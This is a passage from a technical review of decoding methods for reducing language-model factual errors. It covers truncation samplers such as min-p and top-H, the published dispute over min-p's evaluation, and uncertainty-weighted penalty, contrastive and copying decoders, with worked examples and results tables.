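In these experiments, between 60% and 90% of errors were uncertain enough for a threshold to catch. Both ends of that range come from the slips that Simhi and colleagues induced. In the results of Li and colleagues, a threshold caught 66% to 70% of errors before training and 78% to 81% after it, while also rejecting one right answer in five. A decoder that replaces answers instead of withholding them will correct a smaller share of errors, since it also has to find a better answer.

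Which errors count as confident depends on the threshold. The hardest to remove are those on which every sample agrees, because any threshold that rejects them also rejects every right answer on which all the samples agree. Drawing more samples would expose some of these errors. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9, ten samples will all give it 35% of the time, but fifty samples will all give it only 0.5% of the time. If its probability is 0.999, even fifty samples will usually all agree.

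None of these percentages can be carried over to another model or set of questions. The most basic reason is that they depend on the total number of errors. Suppose two models each make five high-certainty errors per 100 questions, but one makes 10 errors in all and the other makes 50. The same threshold for flagging uncertain answers would catch 50% of the first model's errors and 90% of the second's. If a model improves only by making fewer uncertain errors, the threshold would therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

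*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports results for 38 models on graduate economics problems. The best model got 83% right and the weakest 27%, and differences of this size are normal. Average accuracy across models ranged from 0.3% on the hardest problem to 98.7% on the easiest, so the choice of questions affects measured accuracy at least as much as the choice of model.

How often each cause occurs also depends on the system and the questions. A system that reads retrieved documents will encounter more misleading context than one that answers from memory, and questions about popular myths will draw out more false beliefs. Simhi and colleagues found in *HACK* that even models that know the same facts get different questions wrong, so they built a separate test set for each model. Anyone who deploys an uncertainty-aware decoder therefore has to measure what share of wrong answers are high-certainty,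 using the system's own questions and answers that people have checked. If 20 of 100 wrong answers are high-certainty, the margin of error for that share is about 8 percentage points in either direction.

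## Experiments that adjust sampling randomness at each token

Random sampling sometimes picks a wrong answer even when the model gives the right one the highest probability. Excluding improbable tokens or lowering the temperature reduces such errors with almost no extra computation. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, so it is the baseline that a more sophisticated sampler has to beat on factual questions.

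### Which tokens each rule keeps

Top-k and top-p have fixed cutoffs, a number of tokens and a share of the probability. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p, whose cutoff moves with the model's confidence. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's:

$$p(v \mid x) \ge p_{\text{base}} \cdot \max_{u} p(u \mid x)$$

The fraction $p_{\text{base}}$ is usually 0.05 or 0.1. Min-p looks only at the top token, so it ignores how the rest of the probability is distributed. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Top-H Decoding*, instead limit the entropy of the tokens that remain. Top-H adds tokens in order of probability and stops before the entropy of the kept set, rescaled to sum to 1, exceeds a fraction $\alpha$ of the original entropy:

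$$H(q) \le \alpha H(p), \qquad \alpha = 0.4$$

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Canberra 0.80, Sydney 0.07, Melbourne 0.05, Perth 0.04 and Brisbane 0.03, with the last 0.01 spread evenly over 50,000 other tokens. Asked to name a French city, it gives eight cities probabilities of 0.22, 0.18, 0.15, 0.13, 0.11, 0.09, 0.07 and 0.05. These tokens survive at a temperature of 1:

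| Rule | Peaked distribution (Australia) | Flat distribution (France) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p at 0.9 | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | The first seven cities |
| Min-p at 0.1 | Canberra | All eight cities |
| Top-H at 0.4 | Canberra, Sydney | The first two cities |

Min-p's cutoff is 0.08 in the first case and 0.022 in the second. With top-p, the system would still name a wrong capital 13% of the time. Top-H is surprisingly strict on the flat distribution. With 1,000 equally likely tokens, it would keep 15, while top-p would keep 900 and min-p would keep all of them.

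At a temperature of 2, the 50,000 unlikely tokens in the Australian example together hold 93% of the probability. Top-p now keeps about 44,600 of them, and the chance of sampling Canberra falls to 4%. Min-p keeps only the five cities, which gives Canberra a 51% chance, but greedy decoding would choose Canberra every time.

Min-p also becomes less strict as the temperature rises if the decoder applies temperature before truncation. It then keeps a token whose original probability is at least $p_{\text{base}}^{\,T}$ times the top token's. With $p_{\text{base}}$ at 0.1, that threshold is 10% of the top token's probability at a temperature of 1, 1% at 2 and 0.1% at 3. Another rule, top-nσ, keeps tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the largest. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) explains that top-nσ and top-k keep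 the same tokens at every temperature, while the tokens that top-p and min-p keep depend on whether temperature or truncation is applied first. If truncation came first in the example, min-p would keep only Canberra at any temperature.

None of these rules can remove the top token, even when it is wrong. If the model had given Sydney a probability of 0.80 and Canberra 0.07, min-p would have removed Canberra, the right answer, and the model would have been wrong every time instead of most of the time.

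### Temperature set from entropy

A decoder can also choose a new temperature at each step from the current token entropy $H$. A simple rule of this kind is

$$T = T_0\, e^{-\theta/H}$$

With $T_0$ at 1 and $\theta$ at 0.5, the temperature would be 0.57 for the Australian question (entropy 0.90 nats) and 0.78 for the French one (1.99 nats). At 0.57, Canberra's probability would rise from 0.80 to 0.97. *EDT* (2024) proposes setting the temperature from entropy and reports better results than existing temperature strategies on several generation tasks, although no single combination of settings worked for all of them.

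This rule, min-p and top-H all allow more variety when the model is uncertain. That suits story writing, where uncertainty usually means that many continuations would work. It is probably wrong for factual questions, because a calibrated model that has to answer is right most often when it gives its most likely answer. A decoder meant to reduce factual errors would instead lower the temperature when the model is uncertain.

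### What the min-p paper claimed

The min-p paper was an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, where it was the 18th highest-scoring submission. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improved both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. They tested it on GSM8K, on GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four answer options) and on creative writing. These are the accuracy percentages for Mistral 7B:

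| Temperature | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 39.35 | 39.35 | 27.68 | 27.68 |
| 0.7 | 36.09 | 35.18 | 29.02 | 29.18 |
| 1.0 | 27.67 | 30.86 | 25.00 | 25.89 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 18.42 | 24.78 | 28.13 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 6.21 | 6.47 | 26.34 |

Min-p clearly does better than top-p at temperatures of 1.5 and 2. On mathematics, though, its accuracy at 1.5 is less than half that of greedy decoding, so min-p reduces the loss from high temperatures but doesn't prevent it. The GPQA scores are a poor measure of knowledge. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a score of 6% means that the model mostly failed to produce a usable answer.

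Nguyen and colleagues also reported that the best min-p scores beat greedy decoding. On GSM8K, they listed gains of 0.98 percentage points for Mistral 7B and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller gain amounts to two questions out of 1,319. The largest gain was on GPQA, where Llama 3.2 3B went from 27.2% to 32.4%. But 32.4% was the highest of 18 min-p scores, each with a standard error of about 2 points, and top-p reached 30.4% with the same model.

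A separate set of results looks better for min-p. With much stricter fractions of 0.3 to 0.7 and temperatures of 0.5 to 1, Mistral 7B scored between 39.4% and 44.1% on GSM8K, always above the greedy score. But some of these settings are so strict that they should almost reproduce greedy decoding. At a fraction of 0.7 and a temperature of 0.5, min-p keeps an alternative token only if it is at least 84% as probable as the top one, yet the model scored 42.0%. This set has no greedy run of its own, so a difference in set-up may explain part of the gap from the greedy score.

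In the human evaluation, 54 participants rated stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity on a scale from 1 to 10. The model generated the stories at three temperatures and with two settings of each sampler, one meant to give low diversity and the other high diversity. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p scored consistently higher than top-p.

### The re-analysis

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, June 2025) disputed all of the main evidence in Nguyen and colleagues' paper. A third of the data were participants' ratings of stories from basic sampling, which uses temperature but no truncation. Nguyen and colleagues had left these ratings out without explanation, and later added them to the table.

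Schaeffer and colleagues then compared min-p with basic sampling and with top-p in the high-diversity setting, for both ratings and all three temperatures. Of these 12 comparisons, five favoured min-p at the usual 5% significance level. Running 12 tests makes a false positive more likely, and after the standard correction for this, only the quality comparison with basic sampling at a temperature of 3 remained significant. The original analysis had pooled all the data into a single test, including the low-diversity setting, where top-p used a threshold of 0.1 and produced nearly identical stories, which lowered top-p's average.

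The re-analysis of GSM8K was much larger than the original test, covering nine models, each in a base and a post-trained version, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. It used six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p, and ran every combination with three random seeds. To make the comparison fair, Schaeffer and colleagues drew the same number of configurations for each sampler, took the best score, and averaged over 150 repetitions. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post with the same title, reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 model versions and that top-p was better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompt format suited only Llama models. A second sweep with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p was ahead for two post-trained Gemma 2 models.

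The samplers' best scores in this sweep were bound to be close, because every sampler is greedy decoding at a temperature of zero and they barely differ at low temperatures. The result is strong evidence against the claim that min-p raises the best achievable accuracy on grade-school mathematics, but it does not contradict the finding that min-p loses less accuracy at a temperature of 1.5. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly support a benefit at high temperatures.

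### The reply and the second human study

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new human study, which they say confirmed their findings. They had discovered that the software used in the first study applied temperature after truncation, which made the samplers more alike. Participants had also given 7 or 8 out of 10 to a story that was plainly incoherent. The new study applied temperature first, used complete stories and told participants to penalize incoherence. These are the average quality ratings for the stricter settings:

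| Temperature | Basic sampling | Top-p at 0.9 | Min-p at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 | 6.67 | 7.57 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 7.37 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 5.80 |

With looser settings, min-p scored 6.03 at a temperature of 2, against 1.37 for top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p wins clearly only at high temperatures, where its own ratings are lower than at milder ones, so a user who wants the best story gains nothing from it.

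For the new study, the paper reports a min-p diversity rating of 7.80 at a temperature of 2, but Schaeffer and colleagues say the published data give 5.80. A rating of 7.80 would be the study's highest for diversity, while 5.80 would be lower than every sampler's diversity rating at a temperature of 1. The revised paper still prints 7.80. It also gives Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B identical min-p scores on GSM8K at temperatures of 1.5, 2 and 3, which looks like a copying error.

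Both sides' data are consistent with min-p being useful to someone who has a reason to sample at a high temperature and making little difference otherwise. A later paper, *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), found a similar pattern when it compared several samplers on tasks with long inputs. At the lowest temperature in one comparison, top-p scored 31.1, min-p 30.3 and top-nσ 29.8. At a temperature of 1.5, they scored 13.4, 23.9 and 28.5. Top-nσ's score fell the least, but it was still below top-p's score at the lowest temperature.

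### Why unequal tuning misleads

A method tested at more settings will look better on average, even if it has no advantage. Suppose two samplers are equally good at every setting, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If one sampler is tested at 2 settings and the other at 20, their best scores will be too high by about 0.6 and 1.9 points on average, so the second sampler will appear about 1.3 points better.

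In the min-p paper's creative-writing test, a judge model compared each text with one from basic sampling at a temperature of 1, and the score was the share of wins, adjusted for length. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p was tested with about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as basic sampling. The best min-p setting scored 58.1%, but it scored 53.8% when run again with another random seed, slightly below the best top-p setting at 54.7%. Greedy decoding scored 49.9%. A method that varies the temperature between 0.5 and 1.5 according to entropy scored only 34.9% on its own, and a similar version scored 54.4% when combined with min-p.

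The evidence for top-H has a related weakness. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from 17 values, using 50 prompts from a dataset they also used to test the method, but they gave top-k only three settings and min-p and top-p one each. The paper's headline gain of 25.63 percentage points over min-p comes from Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K at a temperature of 2, where top-H scored 39.35% and min-p 13.72%. Nguyen and colleagues had reported 52.08% for min-p with the same model, benchmark, temperature and min-p fraction.

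The two papers also disagree at a temperature of 1:

| Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, temperature 1 | Top-p at 0.9 | Min-p at 0.1 | Top-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues | 67.93% | 48.90% | 76.35% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 80.36% | 82.18% | not tested |

Differences in software or prompts can evidently change a score by more than 30 points, far more than most of the claimed gains. Top-H may still be better than min-p under identical conditions, but its main results include no baseline for greedy decoding, which scored 84.91% with this model in tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

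*Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026) explains why truncation samplers are hard to compare fairly. Most truncation rules, including top-k, top-p and min-p, keep the most probable tokens down to some cutoff. At any single step, two such rules differ only in where they place the cutoff, so one rule's set of tokens contains the other's. A gain from a stricter setting can therefore be mistaken for a gain from a better rule. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by trying the same number of settings for each sampler, choosing among them on one set of questions and reporting the results on another.

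### Does temperature change the number of factual errors?

The tests of min-p and top-H measured performance on mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, as well as the quality of open-ended writing, but did not count false statements. Several recent studies have found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 usually has little effect on current models' factual answers.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 knowledge questions with four recent open-weight models. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar stability when models answered from a supplied text. Most scores for similarity to the reference answer changed by 0.01 to 0.02, but Falcon-7B, an older model,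 fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports much larger effects. Every model became less accurate as temperature rose, and some small Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy. However, the study included only questions that the model had already answered correctly. It exaggerates the net loss because it left out wrong answers that randomness could have corrected.

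The largest study appears to favour higher temperatures. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs each. Some questions asked about people or things that did not appear in the documents, so any specific answer was an invention. A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, but the fewest inventions in only 47%. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

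That conclusion doesn't follow, because of the same tuning problem. The other 53% is split among three temperatures, each of which had its own chance to come out best. If temperature made no difference, zero would come out best about 25% of the time, so 47% is evidence in its favour. The differences were also mostly small. With the shortest documents, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 points, while the gap between the best and worst models was over 70.

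One likely reason for the small effect is that post-training tends to concentrate probability on a single answer, so sampling and greedy decoding usually agree.

Roig found that, with long inputs, some models fell into endless repetition up to 48 times as often under greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) as at a temperature of 1. The problem was negligible at 32,000 tokens of input but serious at 128,000 and above. Greedy decoding remains a sensible default for short factual answers, but with very long inputs, a moderate temperature may be worth a small loss of accuracy if it prevents the model from failing to finish.

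## Experiments that penalize or reweight uncertain tokens

Temperature and truncation never move a lower-ranked token to the top, so they can't help at a step where the model ranks a wrong token first. A decoder can help there if it changes the scores, either by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty or by comparing the model's probabilities with a second set, such as those the same model computes without a source document. Most of these experiments count statements that an image, table or document does not support, so they measure faithfulness to a source, which is not always the same as truth.

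### A penalty inside beam search

In 2021, Xiao and Wang first tested whether uncertain words are wrong more often. They trained four image-captioning models and checked by hand whether about 400 verbs per model fit the picture. In captions from the Transformer, the architecture that today's language models use, 3% of the verbs with a token entropy of at most 0.8 did not fit, compared with 44% of those above 4. The unrounded 43.75% equals 7 in 16, so the high-entropy group may have been very small. But the error rate also rose in the other three models, from 0% to between 22% and 31%.

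A second test used a model that turns Wikipedia tables into sentences. Judges found 99% of sentences faithful to the table among the 5% with the lowest average uncertainty, 79% among the middle 5% and 41% among the 5% with the highest. Fluency also fell, from 100% to 46%, so high uncertainty was associated with bad sentences in general, not only unfaithful ones.

For individual words, uncertainty was only weakly correlated with hallucination. In the captions, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.36 for epistemic uncertainty, measured as disagreement within an ensemble of models, and 0.13 to 0.30 for aleatoric uncertainty. Decoding that relies on such a weak signal will penalize many correct words.

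Xiao and Wang built the penalty into beam search. Each partial text $y$ receives the score

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda\,u(y \mid x),$$

where $u$ is the uncertainty added up over the steps so far and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. All candidates for the next token come from the same distribution and therefore share its entropy. The penalty can't reorder words that continue the same text, and it would have no effect on greedy decoding. It works only by favouring partial texts that avoid uncertain steps.

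Suppose a biography has reached "She was born", and the model gives "in" a probability of 0.7 and "abroad" 0.3. After "in", it gives Vienna 0.5, Prague 0.3 and Budapest 0.2. After "abroad", it ends the sentence with a probability of 0.98. For simplicity, the penalty here uses the entropy of a single model, with $\lambda$ at 0.5. The first step adds the same uncertainty to both texts, so the table leaves it out:

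| Text | Log probability | Entropy at the second step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She was born in Vienna" | −1.05 | 1.03 | −1.56 |
| "She was born abroad." | −1.22 | 0.10 | −1.27 |

Ordinary beam search selects "in Vienna", and the penalized version selects "abroad". The new sentence is true if she was born in any of the three cities, but it is less informative. The penalty does not prevent errors that the model is confident in. If the model had learned the wrong birthplace and gave it a probability of 0.98 after "in", the entropy there would be only 0.10, and the penalized search would select the false sentence by a wide margin.

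The captioning results show the same trade-off on a larger scale. These figures are for one of the four models, using an ensemble of five copies:

| Penalty | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated objects | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Epistemic, $\lambda$ = 40 | 6,912 | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Epistemic, $\lambda$ = 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Aleatoric, $\lambda$ = 4 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 28.4% |

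The strongest epistemic penalty removed about 170 hallucinated objects and about 670 correct ones. At half that strength, it removed about 110 hallucinated objects and 300 correct ones. The aleatoric penalty was much worse. It pushed the model towards predictable wording even when several descriptions would have been correct, and more than a quarter of the captions became generic sentences, such as a statement that there was no image to describe.

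On sentences generated from tables, a weak penalty raised faithfulness from 79% to 84% but lowered fluency from 92% to 83%. Doubling the penalty reduced faithfulness to 80% and fluency to 73%. Each figure comes from 100 sentences, so the 5-point gain in faithfulness is within the margin of error. In one example, the unpenalized model wrote that Janet Gaynor won the Academy Award for best actress "for his performance in janet gaynor", and the weak penalty removed the false ending. In another, the doubled penalty kept an athlete's score of 164 but dropped the correct detail that it came from the 2008 Summer Olympics.

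### Comparing two sets of probabilities

A second set of probabilities can reorder the candidates at a single step. Huang gives a general formula that covers many of these contrastive methods:

$$s(v) = a \log p_+(v) - b \log p_-(v)$$

Here $p_+$ is the prediction the decoder prefers and $p_-$ is a reference. A word's score rises if the word is more probable under $p_+$ than under $p_-$.

*Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022) uses entropy to decide when to apply such a contrast. The reference is the model's prediction without the source article. When entropy is below a threshold, $b$ is zero and decoding proceeds as usual. Above the threshold, $b$ is positive and the decoder favours words that the article makes more probable.

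Suppose the article describes a fire in Leeds. The model divides the remaining probability among five other cities, so the entropy is about 1.5 nats, above a threshold of 1. With $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0.1, the scores are:

| Next word | Probability with the article | Probability without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.80 |
| Leeds | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.66 |

London is a common word in news reports and is probable even without the article, so the contrast lowers its score and it no longer ranks first. The calculation would be identical if the article were wrong about Leeds. Huang gives the example of a wrong date in a source passage, where the contrast can make an answer more faithful to the passage but less accurate.

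Large values of $b$ can also favor very improbable words. With $b$ at 1, Leeds would score 2.9, but a word with a probability of 0.001 with the article and 0.000001 without it would score 6.9, so the decoder would choose it. Contrastive decoders therefore usually consider only words that are fairly probable under the preferred prediction.

The choice of reference determines which kind of bias the contrast removes. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, suspected that a text's topic leads models to write what is typical of that topic and neglect the details. They compare each word's probability with its probability given only the topic, and report more faithful summaries on XSum, a set of BBC news articles. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026), a method for reasoning, instead creates a confused reference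 by hiding words that the model had written with high confidence. It describes the benefit as sharper predictions at uncertain steps, which are an improvement only if the right word gains probability.

### Uncertainty-Aware Contrastive Decoding

The reference can also come from another model. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Contrastive Decoding*, contrast an "expert" model with a "base" model, usually a smaller one, and recompute their weights at every step. If $z^E$ and $z^B$ are the two models' logits, the decoder picks the token with the highest value of

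$$2w_E\,z^E_v - w_B\,z^B_v, \qquad w_E = \frac{G_E}{G_E + G_B}, \qquad w_B = 1 - w_E.$$

The quantity $G$, which they call energy, is supposed to measure each model's confidence. At a temperature of 1 it is

$$G = \ln \sum_v e^{z_v + \ell} = H + \sum_v p_v z_v + \ell,$$

where $H$ is token entropy, the middle term is the average logit, and $\ell$ is a running total of the logits the model gave to the tokens chosen so far.

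Entropy has a plus sign in this formula, so when the other terms are equal, the more uncertain model gets more weight. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens and $\ell$ left out, a model with logits of 10, 0 and 0 is almost certain and has an energy of 10.0. A model with logits of 10, 10 and 10 gives every token the same probability and has an energy of 11.1, so it gets 53% of the weight. As the text grows, $\ell$ usually dominates, because entropy cannot exceed 10.4 nats with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The method therefore accounts for uncertainty less than its name suggests, although it may still work for other reasons.

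Lee and colleagues tested it mainly on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. For multiple-choice questions, one measure is how often the best answer ranks first, and another is how much of the probability goes to true answers. These are the results for Llama 2 chat models, with ranges covering three settings for how much past logits count:

| Decoder | Best answer first | Probability on true answers |
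|---|---|---|
| 13B alone, greedy | 37.8% | 55.7% |
| 13B and 7B, fixed contrast | 28.2% | 54.9% |
| 13B and 7B, weights from entropy | 33.8–35.8% | 61.6–64.7% |
| 13B and 7B, weights from energy | 36.5–38.0% | 66.7–67.3% |

The method clearly beats fixed contrast, but it ranks the best answer first only about as often as the larger model alone. The version that uses entropy directly does worse than the larger model alone on this measure. The second measure improves much more, but contrast changes the probabilities themselves, so this improvement does not necessarily mean fewer false answers.

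The combined method gave truthful free-form answers 90.1% of the time, the same as the 7B model alone and more than the 13B model's 86.3%. Its answers were more informative than either model's. Results were better with the newer Llama 3.2. The 3B model alone ranked the best answer first on 36.8% of questions, fixed contrast with a 1B model raised this to 44.4%, and the new weights raised it to 50.1%.

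An extended version with three models averaged 48.8% across eleven reasoning and knowledge tasks with 200 questions each, compared with 45.4% for the 13B chat model alone and 45.1% for a fixed-weight combination of the same three models. The extended version also used scaling factors chosen between 2 and 3, so the weights may not explain the whole difference. On biomedical questions, a combination of two specialized 7B models averaged 36.2%, while a fixed-weight combination with a 70B model averaged 38.1%.

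### Copying from legal documents when the model is uncertain

When a system supplies documents with a question, the decoder can use uncertainty to decide how closely to follow them. Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, designed such a method for legal text, where exact wording matters. At each step, the decoder compares the model's hidden state with the states stored for each position in the documents. It finds the most similar positions and looks at which tokens follow them, which gives a second distribution, $p_{\text{copy}}$. The decoder then mixes the two:

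$$p(v) = \lambda\,p_{\text{model}}(v) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{copy}}(v), \qquad \lambda = e^{-H/\ln|V|}$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The method also averages $\lambda$ with its recent values to avoid sudden jumps.

Suppose a contract requires sixty days' notice, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.45 to "thirty", 0.40 to "sixty" and 0.15 to "ninety". The entropy is 1.01 nats, so with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, $\lambda$ is 0.91 and the copy distribution has a weight of 0.09. If the copy distribution assigns 0.90 to "sixty" and 0.05 to each of the others, the mixture assigns 0.41 to "thirty" and 0.45 to "sixty", making the correct word the most likely.

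The correction is gentle because the formula divides entropy by its largest possible value, which real text rarely approaches. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured this ratio for image-reading models and found that it mostly lay between 0.008 and 0.059 at the steps where the model commits to an answer. CoCoLex's formula would turn these values into copying weights of about 1% to 6%. *Knowledge Injection Exists in MoE?* (2026) uses the same ratio directly as the weight of a contrastive prediction, so its interventions are probably just as mild at most steps.

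Santosh and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models, the general Mistral and the legal model Saul, on five datasets of contracts, regulations and court decisions. A trained checker, AlignScore, compared each answer with a reference answer for correctness and with the supplied passages for faithfulness. These are averages of the published scores over the five datasets:

| Decoder | Mistral: correctness / faithfulness | Saul: correctness / faithfulness |
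|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 55.6 / 78.1 | 41.0 / 69.1 |
| Contrast with and without the passages | 53.5 / 76.8 | 39.7 / 69.2 |
| Copying with a fixed weight | 63.9 / 81.0 | 55.4 / 75.9 |
| Copying weighted by entropy (CoCoLex) | 65.0 / 81.9 | 57.4 / 77.8 |

Copying with a fixed weight added 8 to 14 points of correctness, and entropy added another one or two. Some reference answers are passages taken directly from the documents, which favours a method that copies.

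A legal expert rated the faithfulness of answers to 25 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.24 with ordinary decoding and 4.44 with CoCoLex. This agrees with the automatic scores, but one rater and 25 questions are limited evidence. All the tests drew passages from documents already known to be relevant. If a search had returned the wrong contract, CoCoLex would still have copied from it whenever the model was unsure. Generation took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding.

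### Deciding whether to trust a retrieved passage

Search results are often irrelevant, so a decoder may also need to ignore them. Sui, Xu and colleagues, in *ECD*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, run the model once with the retrieved passage and once without it. The final logits lie between the two results:

$$z = z^{\text{mem}} + w\,(z^{\text{doc}} - z^{\text{mem}}), \qquad w = \frac{U_{\text{mem}}}{U_{\text{mem}} + U_{\text{doc}}}$$

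If the passage makes the model more certain, its uncertainty $U_{\text{doc}}$ is smaller and the passage gets more weight.

Earlier methods used entropy for $U$. Sui and colleagues object that entropy is high when several answers are right, as with "What are the main programming languages?", and low when a model confidently repeats an outdated fact. They instead treat the 25 largest logits, with negative values set to zero, as amounts of evidence. Their $U$ is the product of an entropy-like measure of how evenly the evidence is spread and a measure that falls as the total evidence grows. The latter measure is essentially the one that Zhou and colleagues used to study misleading context. Logits of 10, 8 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 82, 80 and 77, but the new $U$ treats the second set as much stronger evidence.

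However, the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so standard training does not directly make the overall level of the logits represent evidence. A model that saw an outdated fact thousands of times may also have large logits for it. The experiments therefore support the measure more persuasively than the argument behind it does.

These are the percentages of exactly matching answers for the post-trained Llama 3 8B:

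| Passage and decoder | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage, ordinary decoding | 61.6 | 36.5 | 35.9 |
| Correct passage, ordinary decoding | 84.3 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| Correct passage, ECD | 85.4 | 62.2 | 50.8 |
| Tenth-ranked search result, ordinary decoding | 37.6 | 22.4 | 25.5 |
| Tenth-ranked search result, ECD | 62.3 | 45.2 | 40.8 |

ECD makes almost no difference when the passage is correct. When the passage is poor, ordinary decoding does worse than it would with no passage, and ECD prevents that loss. Adaptive Contrastive Decoding, an earlier method that sets the weight by entropy, achieved about four fifths of ECD's average gain. Entropy is apparently enough to detect most unhelpful passages, even though it is misleading in the cases Sui and colleagues describe.

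With the top search result, which is closer to normal use, ECD averaged 51.9% on four datasets, compared with 49.6% for the best entropy-based method and 47.3% for ordinary decoding. Varying the weight at each step mattered more here than in CoCoLex, since the best fixed weight averaged only 47.9%. None of these methods could decline to answer, so more correct answers also meant fewer wrong ones, except where exact matching marked a correct answer wrong because of its wording.

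The results change when a passage contradicts what the model learned. In one test, Sui and colleagues used passages that had a wrong name in place of the right one, and counted the wrong name as correct. A decoder that always amplifies the passage's influence did best, and ECD did about as well as ordinary decoding. The uncertainty of the two predictions doesn't determine whether the document or the model should take priority, so someone has to decide.

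### Disagreement between a model's layers

A model computes each prediction in a series of layers, and its internal representation of a phrase changes from one layer to the next. *Listen to the Layers* (Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes that a model is more likely to be hallucinating when this representation changes a lot in the middle layers, where earlier research located much of a model's factual recall. The paper's decoder, CoCoA, uses these changes as its signal instead of output entropy.

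CoCoA follows greedy decoding until at least one other token has 30% or more of the top token's probability. It then writes a short continuation for each such token. For each continuation $S$, it averages the hidden states over the tokens and computes how much the direction of this average changes between consecutive middle layers. The resulting disagreement $D(S)$ enters the score

$$\log p(S)\,\bigl[1 + \alpha D(S)\bigr].$$

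Log probabilities are negative, so more disagreement lowers the score, especially for improbable continuations. With $\alpha$ at 1, a continuation with a log probability of −1.0 and a disagreement of 0.5 scores −1.5. Another with a log probability of −1.2 and a disagreement of 0.2 scores −1.44, so it ranks higher despite being less probable.

The baselines were greedy decoding, DoLa, DeCoRe (a contrast with a deliberately weakened copy of the model, adjusted by entropy) and Diver, which chooses continuations by their connection to the prompt. The TruthfulQA prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, and the judge usually counted that reply as truthful. The results for Llama 3.1 8B therefore need to be separated:

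| Decoder | Truthful, all replies | Declined | Truthful among actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 66.0% | 13.5% | 60.7% |
| DeCoRe | 68.5% | 33.8% | 55.1% |
| CoCoA without the penalty ($\alpha$ = 0) | 76.3% | 23.3% | 71.9% |
| CoCoA with the penalty ($\alpha$ = 1) | 80.0% | 22.1% | 73.7% |

DeCoRe appears slightly more truthful than greedy decoding only because it declined to answer far more often. When it did answer, it was less truthful. Most of CoCoA's improvement remains without the layer penalty, so it must come from comparing short continuations instead of single tokens. Among replies that gave an answer, the penalty added about 2 points of truthfulness. It improved informativeness more, from 55.4% to 62.8% across all replies.

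The comparison with greedy decoding may be inexact because the two decoders may not have answered the same questions. Subbalakshmi and colleagues state that they used all 817 questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 817 gives 66.00%, whereas 264 out of 400 does.

CoCoA did not help every model. With Qwen2.5 14B, the share of questions the model declined rose from 22.5% to 37.3%, while the share of its answers that were truthful fell from 60.0% to 59.4%. In Llama's summaries, truthfulness rose from 73.0% to 74.3% on 1,000 dialogues and from 73.1% to 76.9% on 1,000 news articles. Generation took about 1.3 times as long as greedy decoding, compared with 6.2 times for Diver. Huang recommends comparing such methods at equal compute, because a decoder that examines several continuations has more chances to avoid an error than a single pass does.

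### Keeping several words open at once

LEAD, a method for reasoning models that read images, avoids choosing a word when entropy is high. In *Thinking in Uncertainty*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed that false descriptions often follow words such as "because", "however" and "wait", which tend to have high entropy. These transition words can determine where the reasoning goes next, even though they make no factual claims.

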